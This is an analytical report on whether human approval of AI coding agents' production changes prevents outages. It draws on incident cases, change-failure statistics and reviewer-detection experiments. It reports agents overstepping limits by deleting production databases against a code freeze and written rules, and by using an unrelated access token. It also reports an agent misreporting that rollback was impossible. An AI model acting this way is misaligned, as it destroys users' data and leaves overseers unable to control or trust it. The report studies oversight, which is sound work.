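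Ji and colleagues recommend keeping a person in the loop for shared control planes and consider full autonomy reasonable for tasks on single objects. Their results support the first recommendation better than the second. On the single-object tasks, agents succeeded safely in only about 24% to 35% of runs, and deleting even a small package is irreversible if no copy exists.

Another limit is that Haiku 4.5 and Codex-5.1-mini are small models from before the current generation. Stronger models may guess better or ask more often. It would be useful to know which, because people might check a model less if it guesses better.

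The test had no approval step, so it also can't show how many oversteps a person would have stopped. The person who typed "that old alert" would probably notice the wrong alert in an approval request, as long as the request named it. A colleague reviewing the same request wouldn't know which alert the first person meant. The best reviewer for catching changes to the wrong thing may therefore be whoever gave the instruction, which fits awkwardly with the two-person rule.

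### Replit, July 2025

Jason Lemkin, who invests in software companies, spent nine days building a web front end for a database of business contacts using the agent of Replit, a platform that writes and hosts software. He then told the agent to "freeze" the code, according to *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*. When he returned to the project, he found that the agent had deleted the database.

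Lemkin had clearly told the agent not to change anything, and SFist (2025) reports a standing directive to "always show all proposed changes before implementing". This review step existed only as text that the model was supposed to follow, and the agent bypassed it.

The agent was working in development but could reach the production database. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed this in a post that LatestLY reproduces. He said the company had begun separating development and production databases automatically. Replit also announced a mode in which the agent can only plan and, according to Tom's Hardware, an enforced code freeze.

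The agent then wrongly told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible, but he recovered the data anyway, as Fortune (2025) reports. A user who believed the agent might have given up on data that still existed. After a destructive mistake, the platform's documentation and staff are safer sources of recovery options than the agent that made it.

### AWS Cost Explorer, December 2025

In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that the AI coding tool Kiro had caused an outage at AWS the previous December. Four people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that engineers had let Kiro make certain changes, and that it had chosen to "delete and recreate the environment". The interruption lasted 13 hours, according to The Decoder's summary of the report, *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*. The newspaper also said that AWS treated Kiro as an extension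 of the engineer, with the same permissions, and that the change did not need a second person's approval, which AWS would normally require.

Amazon replied that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". The Stack quotes Amazon as saying that the engineer was using a role with broader permissions than expected. Amazon also said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual action. The outage affected only Cost Explorer, which customers use to track spending, in one of 39 regions, and Amazon received no customer inquiries about it.

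The two accounts conflict less than their tone suggests. In both, Kiro was working with an engineer's permissions, which were too broad. Amazon's statement explains why the deletion was possible, and the newspaper reports that Kiro chose to delete the environment. TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* points out that Amazon neither confirmed nor denied that Kiro had done so. As Amazon says, a person with the same permissions could have deleted the environment, but that doesn't show that an engineer would have. Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but it published no comparison.

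It is also unclear what the engineers asked for and whether anyone approved the deletion. Amazon says that Kiro requests authorisation before every action by default, so either somebody had changed that setting and nobody reviewed the deletion, or somebody wrongly approved it. A senior employee told the newspaper that engineers had let the agent "resolve an issue without intervention", which suggests that the setting had been changed. Either way, no second person reviewed the deletion.

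The newspaper reported a second incident, involving another AWS tool, Amazon Q Developer. Amazon first said the incident had not affected a customer-facing AWS service, and later called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". Both statements could be true if the incident was purely internal.

Amazon has since required peer review for production access, which is more informative than its wording about blame. The Stack notes that Amazon didn't specify who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers an agent's access.

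### Amazon's retail site, March 2026

A few weeks later, Amazon's shopping site had four high-severity incidents in a week, including one that kept customers from checking out for six hours, according to *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026). The Financial Times had seen a briefing note that listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors in a run of incidents. Roytburg, citing the newspaper, writes that someone removed the reference before the meeting the note was for.

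Amazon acknowledges that AI was linked to one of the incidents but doesn't say which. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon says none of the incidents involved AI-written code, and that its systems let the engineer's error spread further than it should have.

Here an engineer believed the agent's advice and acted on it, and the agent itself changed nothing. Of the four cases, this is the only one where a person clearly stood between the agent's output and production, and that person didn't stop the error. To catch it, the engineer would have had to know that the wiki was out of date or look up where the advice came from.

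Amazon's next steps are disputed. Rogelberg (2026), in *‘Proceed with caution’*, relays a report that senior engineers would have to sign off on AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues. Amazon denies this. NDTV, citing a Business Insider report on internal documents, describes a 90-day "code safety reset" for 335 critical systems, with two reviews before each deployment. Amazon's denial and NDTV's account could both be true, since the two-review rule would apply to every deployment on those systems, whether or not AI was involved.

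### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes software that car-rental companies use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by the company's founder, Crane, describes how a coding agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted PocketOS's production database on 24 April 2026. The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment when it found credentials that didn't match. It tried to fix this by deleting a volume (a unit of disk storage) at Railway, the company's hosting provider, but the volume held production data.

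To delete the volume, the agent needed an access token, a string of characters that serves as a password for programs. It found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains and didn't know that it could also delete volumes. A single nine-second request deleted the database and the backups stored with it. PocketOS restored a three-month-old copy, so on Saturday morning rental companies had no record of bookings for customers who were already at the counter.

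In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab gives Railway's side. Railway offers tokens limited to one project, but this token covered the whole account, and Abdelwahab concedes that the page for creating tokens didn't make the choice obvious. Customers had 48 hours to undo a deletion made through Railway's website, but the agent used the programming interface, where deletions took effect immediately. Railway has since applied the 48-hour delay there too. It also recovered all the data from its separate disaster backups, although more than 30 hours after the deletion Crane still didn't know whether recovery was possible.

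Railway's interface carried out the deletion request without asking anyone to confirm it, so nobody reviewed it. Cursor's rules for the model forbade destructive git commands unless the user asked for them, but these too were only written instructions. Showing the command to an engineer first might not have helped much, because the request contained the token and an instruction to delete a volume whose identifier began with `3d2c42fb`, but not the word "production". A careful engineer would have asked why a routine staging task needed to delete storage at all, which is a better check than trying to recognise the identifier.

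Much of what people repeat about the agent's reasoning comes from a "confession" it wrote when Crane asked for an explanation. The agent said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database"* rightly advises skepticism about such details. A model asked to explain a disaster will produce a plausible explanation whether or not it matches what led to the command. The request itself and the scope of the token are stronger evidence, because Crane and Railway agree on both.

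Ji and colleagues cite PocketOS as an example of an underspecified instruction, because nobody had told the agent to stay within staging, but the example only partly fits. In UnderSpecBench, the user wants something changed but doesn't say clearly what. At PocketOS, nobody wanted anything deleted, and the agent itself decided on the deletion to get past an obstacle. The same seems to be true of the deletion at Replit. The benchmark doesn't measure how often agents decide on such actions themselves. A clearer description of the task might not have prevented either deletion, but narrower permissions would have.

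Newer models still make such mistakes. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026) reported in July that Claude Opus 5 had confused a production database with a test one, and that backups saved only part of the data.

### Why a list of incidents gives no failure rate

Several organisations collect cases like these. *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, by Cyera, which sells data security, counts 188 in which agents caused damage with no attacker involved. Calculating a failure rate also requires the total number of changes that agents made, which nobody has published. A guess at that total could easily be wrong by a factor of a thousand. The rate would be about one in 5,300 if agents made a million changes, and about one in 5.3 million if they made a billion.

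The count of incidents is unreliable too. Crane wrote a public post within two days, but the Kiro outage became public about two months later, and only because employees talked to a newspaper. Most companies have good reason to keep such events quiet. But adding the published lists together would count some cases more than once, because a famous case can appear in several of them.

The entries can also leave early mistakes uncorrected. OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), from a monitor with AI-generated summaries, classifies the event as causing "permanent data loss", although Lemkin got the data back. Totals based on such entries will overstate losses.

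A human engineer deleted GitLab's production database in 2017, and Ji and colleagues modeled some of their tasks on that incident. Even a perfect count of agents' mistakes wouldn't show whether agents are worse than people. To find out, a company would have to compare similar changes made by people and by agents with similar permissions. Amazon may have the records to do this.

The lists contain only changes that went through, which is their most serious gap for the dispute over approval. If a reviewer at another company refused a request to delete a volume in April, there was no outage and nothing to report. So although the incidents show that agents with broad access sometimes destroy production data and that written rules don't reliably stop them, readers can't tell from them how often review prevents this.

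## How often production changes fail, and whether prior approval helps

Engineers also break production, so an agent's error rate means little without the human rate for comparison. People often confuse the change failure rate, which is the share of changes that cause a failure, with the share of failures that come from changes.

### Two percentages in opposite directions

Suppose a company makes 1,000 production changes in a month. Twenty of them cause outages, and ten more outages come from power cuts, broken hardware and failures at suppliers. The table's first row describes that month, and each later row alters one thing.

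| | Changes | Outages from changes | Other outages | Change failure rate | Share of outages from changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1,000 | 20 | 10 | 2% | 67% |
| Twice as many changes | 2,000 | 40 | 10 | 2% | 80% |
| Better generators and suppliers | 1,000 | 20 | 2 | 2% | 91% |

Each change is equally safe in all three rows, but the share of outages caused by changes (last column) rises from 67% to 91%. A company where changes cause most outages may simply have few outages from other causes, such as power failures.

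A company needs the change failure rate to compare an agent with an engineer, but its customers care more about the number of outages, which also depends on the number of changes. If engineers' changes cause 20 outages, an agent that fails half as often but makes four times as many changes would cause 40.

### How many outages come from changes

Ghosh, Shetty and colleagues (2022) studied severe incidents at Microsoft Teams in *How to Fight Production Incidents?*. According to Satarin's 2023 slides on the paper, code bugs caused 27.0% of the 152 incidents and configuration bugs caused 12.5%. Tian and colleagues, who based SRE-Marathon's mix of faults on this study, cite the combined 39.5% as evidence that many incidents come from changes to the system itself.

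This share is only a rough measure of how many incidents came from failed changes. It could be as high as 52.7%, because another 13.2% of the incidents came from deployment errors, which are also failed changes. It could also be lower, because a code bug can go unnoticed for a year until unusual traffic exposes it, and in that case no recent change caused the incident. Configuration bugs are easier to link to recent changes. Engineers ended 47% of the roughly 19 configuration-bug incidents with a rollback, which suggests that the changes they undid were recent.

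The researchers also excluded about 35% of incidents from the sample because nobody had completed a postmortem, the written review of what went wrong. Microsoft's tools already prevented many kinds of incident, so the sample includes only faults that those tools didn't stop.

Google's estimate is higher. The *Introduction* to its book on site reliability engineering attributes roughly 70% of outages to changes in a live system. Google's *Results of Postmortem Analysis*, based on thousands of postmortems from 2010 to 2017, is consistent with this, with new versions of programs triggering 37% of outages and configuration changes 31%. Google lists only the top eight triggers, and their shares add to 100%, so the true shares of all outages may be a little lower.

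Google and Microsoft probably differ less than 70% and 39.5% suggest, because Google counted what triggered each outage, while the Microsoft researchers counted the underlying cause. If a routine settings change exposes an old bug in a program, Google would count the outage as a configuration push and the Microsoft researchers would count it as a code bug. In *AutoARTS*, a Microsoft study, Dogga, Bansal and colleagues (2023) write that labelling incidents by hand is error-prone and that one root cause can't capture everything that contributed to an incident.

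The Uptime Institute, which certifies data centres and sells resilience assessments, surveys data centre operators about their outages. *Annual outage analysis 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and Weinschenk, 2026) reports that 41% of respondents named configuration or change management failures as a common cause of their major network outages, down nine points from 2025. For major outages of IT systems and software, 51% named them. Only 122 people answered the first question and 74 the second. The percentages are shares of respondents, who could pick up to three causes, so they can't be compared with Google's 70%. Power was the leading primary cause of impactful incidents at data centres themselves, at 45%, and reviewing configuration changes would not prevent those incidents.

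In a related Uptime survey, 87% of 98 respondents who had had an impactful outage said better management, processes or configuration could have prevented it. More approval could be one such improvement, but staff under pressure can skip it like any other procedure. When Uptime asked how human error had contributed to outages, the most common answer, from 59%, was that staff hadn't followed procedures.

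### How many changes fail

The largest recent survey of change failure rates is DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025), which nearly 5,000 technology professionals answered in June and July 2025. According to Research-Driven Engineering Leadership's *What are the 2025 benchmarks for the key DORA metrics?*, 8.5% of teams reported that 2% of their changes or fewer fail, 26% reported between 8% and 16%, and 39.5% reported more than 16%. (The match with Microsoft's 39.5% is a coincidence.) The remaining 26% or so of teams are between 2% and 8%, so the median team's rate is between 8% and 16%.

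These figures are respondents' estimates, and many respondents probably keep no exact count. The definition also varies. Harvey's version, used earlier, counts deployments that need immediate intervention, while DORA (2026) describes the same metric as the percentage of deployments that cause failures in production. A fault that a team discovers three weeks later counts under the second definition but arguably not under the first. The analyst firm RedMonk (2025) reports that the change failure rate was consistently an outlier among DORA's metrics. In 2024 DORA therefore added a second measure of stability, the rework rate, which counts unplanned deployments that follow an incident.

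Stripe, the payments company, shows how much the definition of a failed change matters. According to the blog post *The Rollback Is the Product* (paddo, 2026), Stripe deployed its payments software 5,978 times in a year and automatically rolled back 1,100 of them because they failed their checks. If each rollback counts as a failed change, Stripe's failure rate is 18%, which puts it in DORA's worst group, yet its reliability stayed above 99.999%. Stripe hasn't disclosed how many of the rollbacks were false alarms.

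DX, which sells tools for measuring engineering teams, uses an industry benchmark of 4% for the share of changes that fail. A company at 4% would be average by that benchmark and well within the better half of DORA's. So there is no single human failure rate to judge agents against. A company would do better to compare its agents with its own engineers, counting failures the same way for both.

The change failure rate covers only changes that have already passed automated checks and human review, so comparing it with an agent's raw error rate on a benchmark would make the agent look much worse than it is. Suppose engineers propose 100 changes and 20 are faulty. Automated checks stop ten of these and reviewers stop four more. The company then deploys 86 changes, of which six fail. Its change failure rate is 7%, although 20% of the changes its engineers proposed were faulty.

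### What DORA found about approval boards

Many large companies send production changes to a change advisory board, a committee drawn from outside the team that wrote the change. Forsgren, Humble and Kim examined whether such boards help in *Accelerate* (2018), a book based on DORA's early surveys. They asked respondents which of four arrangements their team used:

- an outside body, such as a manager or a board, approves every production change
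- only high-risk changes, such as changes to databases, need approval
- colleagues review one another's changes
- there is no approval process

Outside approval was correlated with taking longer to get changes into production, deploying less often and recovering more slowly from failures. It was not correlated with a lower change failure rate. Teams that relied on colleagues' reviews, or had no approval process, performed better overall. DORA's 2019 report had similar results, and also found no evidence that more formal approval was associated with fewer failed changes.

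The finding on speed is easy to believe, since a change that waits for a weekly meeting reaches production later. The finding on failures is harder to interpret, because companies don't assign boards at random. They presumably impose them where the systems are old and tangled or where mistakes are expensive. Suppose changes to fragile systems fail 20% of the time without a board and 15% with one, while changes to sturdy systems fail 15% of the time without one. If only the fragile systems have boards, a survey will find a 15% failure rate in both groups and no correlation between boards and failures, even though the boards prevent a quarter of the failures on the systems they cover.

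Outages can also lead companies to set up approval boards. Brush (2020) observes in *Move Fast to Unbreak Things* that engineers' immediate reaction to an outage is to slow changes down. The companies with the strictest approval may therefore be the ones that recently had the most trouble. Brush thinks this reaction makes later failures more likely. One reason could be that engineers bundle edits together when approval is slow.

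Bundling changes into larger deployments also distorts the change failure rate. If a team makes 100 small deployments and 5% fail, it has five failures. If it puts the same work into ten large deployments and 20% fail, it has two failures, though each may be worse and harder to trace. The rate has quadrupled, but the number of failures has fallen by more than half. The rate also doesn't measure severity. A board that stops one deletion of a customer database but lets through every minor mistake would barely change the rate.

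Before-and-after comparisons within one company have a different weakness. Amazon's reported move to two reviews per deployment on critical systems is a poor natural experiment because it followed a bad run of incidents, and failures would probably have become less frequent afterwards even if Amazon had changed nothing.

### The case for approval

DORA's result is mainly an argument against approval by people outside the team. A board member who sees forty unfamiliar changes in an hour can do little more than check that the forms are complete. When an engineer approves an agent's change to a service they run, the review is much more like the review by colleagues that was associated with good performance in the same surveys. Forsgren, Humble and Kim recommend review by colleagues, combined with automated checks, and argue that this can satisfy rules on separation of duties.

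Boards may also help in ways that a failure rate doesn't measure. They can stop two teams from changing the same network on the same night, or delay risky changes until after a busy weekend. Authors also have a reason to prepare a way to undo a change if they expect the board to ask for one.

The most important difference is that a team with no approval process in DORA's surveys still had an engineer who wrote the change, knew something about the system and would hear about it if customers lost their data. That engineer had thought about the consequences, which no person has done when an agent writes a change and nobody reads it. Even if the correlation did mean that approval has no benefit for human-written changes, it would not follow that companies can drop approval for agents.

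Even if this argument is right, people find ways around strict gates. The *Introduction* to Google's reliability book describes developers who respond to launch reviews by having fewer "launches" and more "flag flips" and "incremental updates", or by splitting a product so that fewer of its features need review. The riskiest changes may then go unreviewed. A company that requires approval for an agent's Terraform files but not for its feature flags can expect more changes to be made through flags, if only because engineers will steer their agents to whatever finishes sooner.

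### Cloudflare and AWS, autumn 2025

Cloudflare's servers sit between visitors and many websites. One of its services scores each request on how likely it is to come from a bot, using a file of "features" (properties of the request) that Cloudflare regenerates every few minutes and sends to its whole network. On 18 November 2025, this file brought down much of the network. Cloudflare published its account, *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025*, the same day.

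The trigger was a change to database permissions. Engineers wanted to make users' access to certain underlying tables explicit, which was a sensible security improvement. But the program that built the feature file asked the database for a list of columns with a query that was in essence this:

```
SELECT name, type
FROM system.columns
WHERE table = 'http_requests_features'
```

The query names a table but not its database. Before the change, the program had access to only one table of that name. Afterwards it also had access to a second copy, so the list contained duplicates and the file exceeded the 200-feature limit in Cloudflare's traffic-handling software. That software didn't handle the resulting error and crashed. The disruption lasted nearly six hours. For a while it came and went, because only part of the database had the new permissions, so only some of the regenerated files were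 bad. Engineers at first suspected an attack.

A reviewer of the permissions change would have needed to know that a program elsewhere relied on not seeing those tables, and nothing in the edit indicated this. A reviewer of the query could have asked for it to specify a database name, but the query gave correct results at the time. A reviewer of the traffic software had the best chance of catching the problem, since careful programmers ask what happens when a file is too big. Each of the three changes looked acceptable on its own, and only someone who knew about all three could have predicted the crash.

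A reviewer would have had even less to catch in the AWS outage a month earlier. DynamoDB, a database service on which many other AWS services depend, uses automation to keep its internet address records up to date. According to AWS's summary of the event, one program writes plans for these records and several copies of another program apply them. On 19 October, one copy ran unusually slowly. Another copy applied a newer plan and began deleting old ones. The slow copy then replaced the newer plan with its outdated one, which the clean-up deleted because it was so old. This removed every address for DynamoDB in the region.

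The slow program had checked that its plan was newer than the one in place, but the check was out of date by the time the program acted. An approved Terraform plan can go out of date in the same way. DynamoDB was down for nearly three hours, and the knock-on effects lasted about fourteen hours, according to paddo. Nobody had proposed a change that night, so there was nothing to approve. A reviewer could have caught the flaw only when engineers first wrote the automation, and flaws that depend on exact timing are hard to find by reading code.

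Ten days later, Azure Front Door, which routes traffic to customers' websites, had an outage that lasted about eight and a half hours. Customers' settings had passed through two versions of Microsoft's control software and triggered a dormant bug. Microsoft calls the settings "valid and non-malicious", so a reviewer would have approved them too.

These cases suggest that asking reviewers to try harder would not have prevented the outages. At Cloudflare, a check on the size of the feature file would have been more useful than another approval of the permissions change. But the cases don't show that review is useless against configuration faults. All three companies have extensive safeguards, so simple mistakes rarely become famous outages, and nobody outside Cloudflare knows how many bad permission changes its reviewers have rejected.

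### More changes, and fewer people reading them

Agents and coding assistants have increased the number of changes that would need approval. Monthly merged changes at Spotify more than doubled with AI-assisted development, according to InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026), and Spotify reviewed its reliability controls in response. In June 2026, Guillermo Rauch of the hosting company Vercel said agents triggered more than half of its roughly six million daily deployments, up from under 3% six months earlier. Many of these are previews that customers never see.

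Faros AI, which sells analytics about engineering teams, examined work records from 22,000 developers and found that changes merged without any review rose by 31.3%, from which paddo concludes that a third more changes now reach production unread. But merged changes don't always go live, and the figure is hard to interpret without a starting point. If it is growth in the number of unreviewed changes, and the total number of changes doubled, then the unreviewed share fell by about a third. If it is growth in the share, a rise from 3% to 3.9% would matter much less than one from 30% to 39%.

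New Relic, which sells monitoring software, surveyed 200 engineering leaders in the same month. 94% rated AI-generated code better than human-written code at review, and 78% reported more production incidents traceable to AI-generated code. If both answers are accurate, they weaken the case for approval, because reviewers would be least suspicious of the code that later fails. But more changes cause more incidents even at a constant failure rate, and deciding that an incident is "traceable" to AI takes some judgement. Both companies also profit when customers worry about this, because New Relic sells ways to detect incidents and Faros sells ways to track who reviews what. As paddo points out, neither company matched reviewed changes with their later failures.

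DORA is part of Google, which sells AI tools, so it has an interest in finding that AI helps. It nevertheless found in 2025 that teams that use AI more deliver more but have less stable deliveries. This is another correlation, and since 95% of respondents already used AI at work, it mostly compares heavier users with lighter ones. DX reports that change failure rates have become more volatile, with rates at many organisations rising or falling by about three percentage points. Some companies seem to have got better at handling AI-written changes while others got worse, which an industry average would hide.

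Urgency can shorten review as well. In mid-November 2026, outages hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency within a week, and a network fault led the Federal Aviation Administration to ground flights nationwide. The Associated Press reported that the government and the companies had no evidence that the outages were connected or that an attack caused them. The director of national intelligence blamed the NSA's outage on the rush to patch flaws that AI had found. In May, Donnellan and colleagues had listed patching among the sources of disruption. Urgent patches are difficult for any approval rule, because waiting for review leaves a known flaw open and skipping review may break the service. Nobody has said that an agent made any of the changes involved.

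None of these figures separates the changes that agents wrote and applied from those that engineers made with an assistant's help, so they don't show whether agents fail more often than people or whether approval stops more of their mistakes. A company with many agents could test whether approval prevents ordinary faults by picking low-risk agent changes that are easy to undo, waiving approval for a random half, and counting the failures in each group. If 5% of unapproved changes fail and approval lowers that to 3%, about 1,500 changes in each group would usually be enough to detect the difference.

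The same method would not work for disasters. If one unapproved change in 10,000 destroys data and approval halves that rate, the company would need roughly 470,000 changes in each group, and it would lose data during the test.

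## How many errors reviewers catch

Prior approval can prevent failures only if reviewers notice the faulty changes. Nobody seems to have published a direct measurement of how often reviewers catch faults in an agent's infrastructure changes. An experiment could plant known faults in some agent-written Terraform changes, show engineers both the faulty and unaltered changes with their plans attached, and count how many faulty ones they reject.

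Researchers have run experiments like this with people reviewing ordinary program code and, more recently, with people supervising agents that write small programs or search the web. Reviewers found from 3% to 81% of the planted faults, depending mostly on the kind of fault and whether they were looking for that kind.

### Faults planted in ordinary code

*Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (2021) reports an experiment in which 146 developers reviewed a code change containing one of two vulnerabilities, both caused by failing to check user input. One allowed SQL injection, a well-known attack in which someone types a database command into a form and the program runs it. The other had no equally well-known attack linked to it. Of the 80 developers given the SQL injection vulnerability, 52 (65%) found it, compared with 14 of the 66 (21%) given the other one.

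The researchers then told everyone who had missed the vulnerability that there was one, and let them look again. This raised the share of developers who found it to 81% for SQL injection and 32% for the other, unfamiliar fault.

The code also contained an ordinary bug, which 76 of the 146 developers found in the first review and nobody found in the second. Perhaps people looking for a security hole stop noticing anything else, or perhaps they don't expect to learn much from code they have already read.

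*Less is More* (2022) tested the effect of instructions more directly, by giving different instructions to different groups of developers. The 150 developers reviewed 160 lines of code with two vulnerabilities. The code wrote users' passwords to an error log, and it protected passwords with MD5, an obsolete method.

| Instructions | Found the logged password | Found the obsolete method |
|---|---|---|
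| Nothing about security | 3% | 21% |
| Look for security problems | 46% | 61% |
| The same, with a 22-item checklist | 46% | 57% |
| The same, with a 7-item checklist fitted to the code | 46% | 68% |

(The paper prints 61% for the last figure, but its counts of 28 found and 13 missed give 68%.)

Asking reviewers to look for security problems had a very large effect, and adding a checklist made no significant difference. Without that instruction, only one developer in 33 noticed the logged password, and this person worked at a bank that sent its staff warnings about this mistake. Several who missed it said they had been concentrating on other things, such as how readable the code was. A team would therefore probably do better to ask "does this plan destroy any stored data?" than to ask for a general review, though somebody has to know in advance which question to ask.

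The position of a fault also affects whether reviewers find it. In *First Come First Served* (2022), 106 developers reviewed a change to five files, with one fault in the first file and another in the last. The researchers swapped the two files for about half of the developers. One fault was a mishandled extreme value, which 61% of developers found when it came first and 36% found when it came last. The difference for the other fault was smaller and could be due to chance. Developers kept the first file on screen for 8.6 minutes on average and the last for 6.1, yet nearly three quarters thought the position of the fault had made no difference. GitHub shows files in alphabetical order, so a file's name may affect how well people review it.

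Larger changes are also harder to review. *Associating working memory capacity and code change ordering with code review performance* (Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli, 2019) reports an experiment with 50 participants. *The effects of change decomposition on code review* summarises the results as showing that participants reviewed small changes significantly better. *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?* (2021) compares reviews in the Chromium OS project that caught a security defect with reviews that missed one. The best predictor was the number of directories the change touched, and reviewers were more likely to miss a defect when that number was higher. They did better when they took longer and when they had reviewed the same file before. If agents produce larger templates than engineers would, as some of the evidence on configuration files suggests, reviewers will probably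 catch a smaller share of the faults in them.

### People supervising an agent

The closest thing to a measurement for agents comes from *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), in which 36 people each completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it had a fault that made the supplied checks fail, and in two it had a fault that the checks didn't detect. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions.

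Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent faults (39%). They noticed about 32 (45%) but couldn't always repair them. The share fixed ranged from 8% in one task to 75% in another. Advanced programmers fixed 57% and beginners 17%, though each group had only six or seven people.

In 65 of the 71 cases where participants missed a fault, they had tried to find one by doing something beyond the compulsory check. But in 23 of those cases, they took only a generic step, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own work. In one task, the agent's code for adding up a member's charges ignored refunds. Running it on more charges would never reveal this. A participant had to enter a charge and an equal refund and see that the balance wasn't zero. In five of the 71 cases, participants produced output that exposed the fault but misread it.

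Confidence was a poor guide to success. Participants rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 cases where a silent fault remained. Time spent was a better guide. Participants averaged 10.8 minutes when they recognised the fault and 5.8 minutes when they didn't. After they saw how their first three programs had done, their success rate on silent faults rose from 28% to 51%. Some of that rise could be due to practice, but it suggests engineers would review better if somebody told them which of their past approvals had gone wrong.

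Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output with less checking than one's own work, may explain some of these misses. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, review the research on this bias and argue that long-term use of agents erodes the skills needed to supervise them. They also describe anchoring, in which people agree more readily with a system's decision if they see it before forming their own. An approval request always shows the agent's proposal first. The paper reports no new measurements.

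None of these experiments isolates automation bias, because that would require showing people the same faults in work they believed came from a person. Dissanayake and colleagues' 39% is well within the range from code review experiments without an agent, so many of the faults may simply have been hard to see. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites an eye-tracking study that comes closer. Developers looked longer at code labeled as written by a language model, but they didn't review it more thoroughly overall.

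There is better evidence that a sensible-looking account of the work can mislead people. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), 12 employees of a large technology company judged whether a web-browsing agent's answers were correct. They recognized only 39% of the wrong answers as wrong when shown a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% when shown a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the process seemed reasonable.

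The tasks differed between displays, so the display may not explain the whole gap. In a follow-up with another 12 people, an improved display helped them find errors faster but made no meaningful difference to accuracy, and people who missed an error were more confident that the agent was right. This is a concern with agents that handle incidents, because they send engineers this kind of account, with a hypothesis, some evidence and a list of steps.

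Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, studied people with no software background who supervised an imaginary assistant for a day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 participants who reviewed each action individually blocked 59.6% of the actions that overstepped, and spent about eight seconds on each decision.

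Some of the approvals weren't really mistakes. Thirty of the 34 reviewers let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which many people would welcome. They blocked 68% of the other actions. Twelve let the assistant permanently delete an old work timesheet that nobody had asked it to delete, which is harder to excuse.

*Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) reports much lower detection rates. In three X-ray experiments that a team of agents ran with a human colleague, the human detected 12%, 12% and 26% of the errors made by one group of agents. But the agents also corrected one another, so many errors may have been fixed before the human could notice them. The human was most useful for judging whether results made physical sense, while agents often found problems by reading code and logs. A similar division of work might suit infrastructure,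 where an engineer is more likely than an agent to know, for example, that Friday evening is the busiest time of the week.

### A range for infrastructure changes

The table sets out how far each experiment is from an engineer reviewing an agent's infrastructure change.

| Experiment | Faults caught | Main differences |
|---|---|---|
| *Less is More*, no security instructions | 3% and 21% | Ordinary code, and reviewers weren't looking for this kind of fault |
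| *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, first review | 21% and 65% | Ordinary code, one planted vulnerability |
| *First Come First Served* | 36% to 61% | Ordinary code, five files |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | 39% fixed, about 45% noticed | Short programs that participants could run and test |
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues | 39% to 65% | Answers to web research questions |
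| Yan, approval of every action | 60% | Everyday errands, no software professionals, some approvals a matter of taste |

As a rough guess, reviewers of infrastructure changes notice 20% to 60% of the faults that reach them. They probably do better on familiar faults that are visible on screen, and far worse on faults they have no reason to look for.

The experiments could overestimate or underestimate how many errors reviewers catch at work. The participants knew they were in a study, and the code review researchers excluded people who hadn't taken the task seriously, so reviewers at the end of a working day may do worse. But the participants were also reviewing unfamiliar code, and an engineer who has run a service for years may catch more because they know it well.

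In the earlier example, where reviewers noticed 40% of the remaining faults, waiting for approval was justified only if a bad repair would do as much harm as 12.5 hours of outage. If reviewers notice 60%, the threshold falls to about 8 hours, and if they notice 20%, it rises to 25 hours. At 3%, the rate for the logged password, the threshold would be 167 hours, and waiting would make sense only if a bad repair could cause something like the loss of a database.

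A second reviewer helps less than one might expect, probably because both reviewers tend to miss the same faults. If two people each notice 40% of faults independently, together they notice 64% (1 − 0.6²). But suppose half of the faults are conspicuous and each reviewer notices 75% of them, while the other half are obscure and each reviewer notices 5%. Each reviewer still notices 40% overall, but together they notice 94% of the conspicuous faults and 10% of the obscure ones, or 52% overall. The second case is probably closer to what happens, since Dissanayake and colleagues found such large differences between tasks. If a rule requires two reviews, like the one Amazon reportedly adopted, most of the additional faults caught would be conspicuous ones.

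### What people do with approval requests

All of these rates apply only when somebody reviews the change. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of the 105 who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 64 (61%) also said they often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. Among the other developers, 67% said this, and the difference could easily be due to chance. So a manager can't assume that a developer who reviews code carefully will also review an agent's actions carefully.

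The 61% figure counts anyone who often approves at least one of seven types of action without close review, so the rate for any single type is lower. It ranged from 21% of all respondents for reading secrets to 36% for using the internet or connected tools. One of the seven types covers changes to deployment, infrastructure, databases and production configuration. Developers who inspect diffs were less likely to approve these changes without close review, perhaps because they are used to having something concrete to check.

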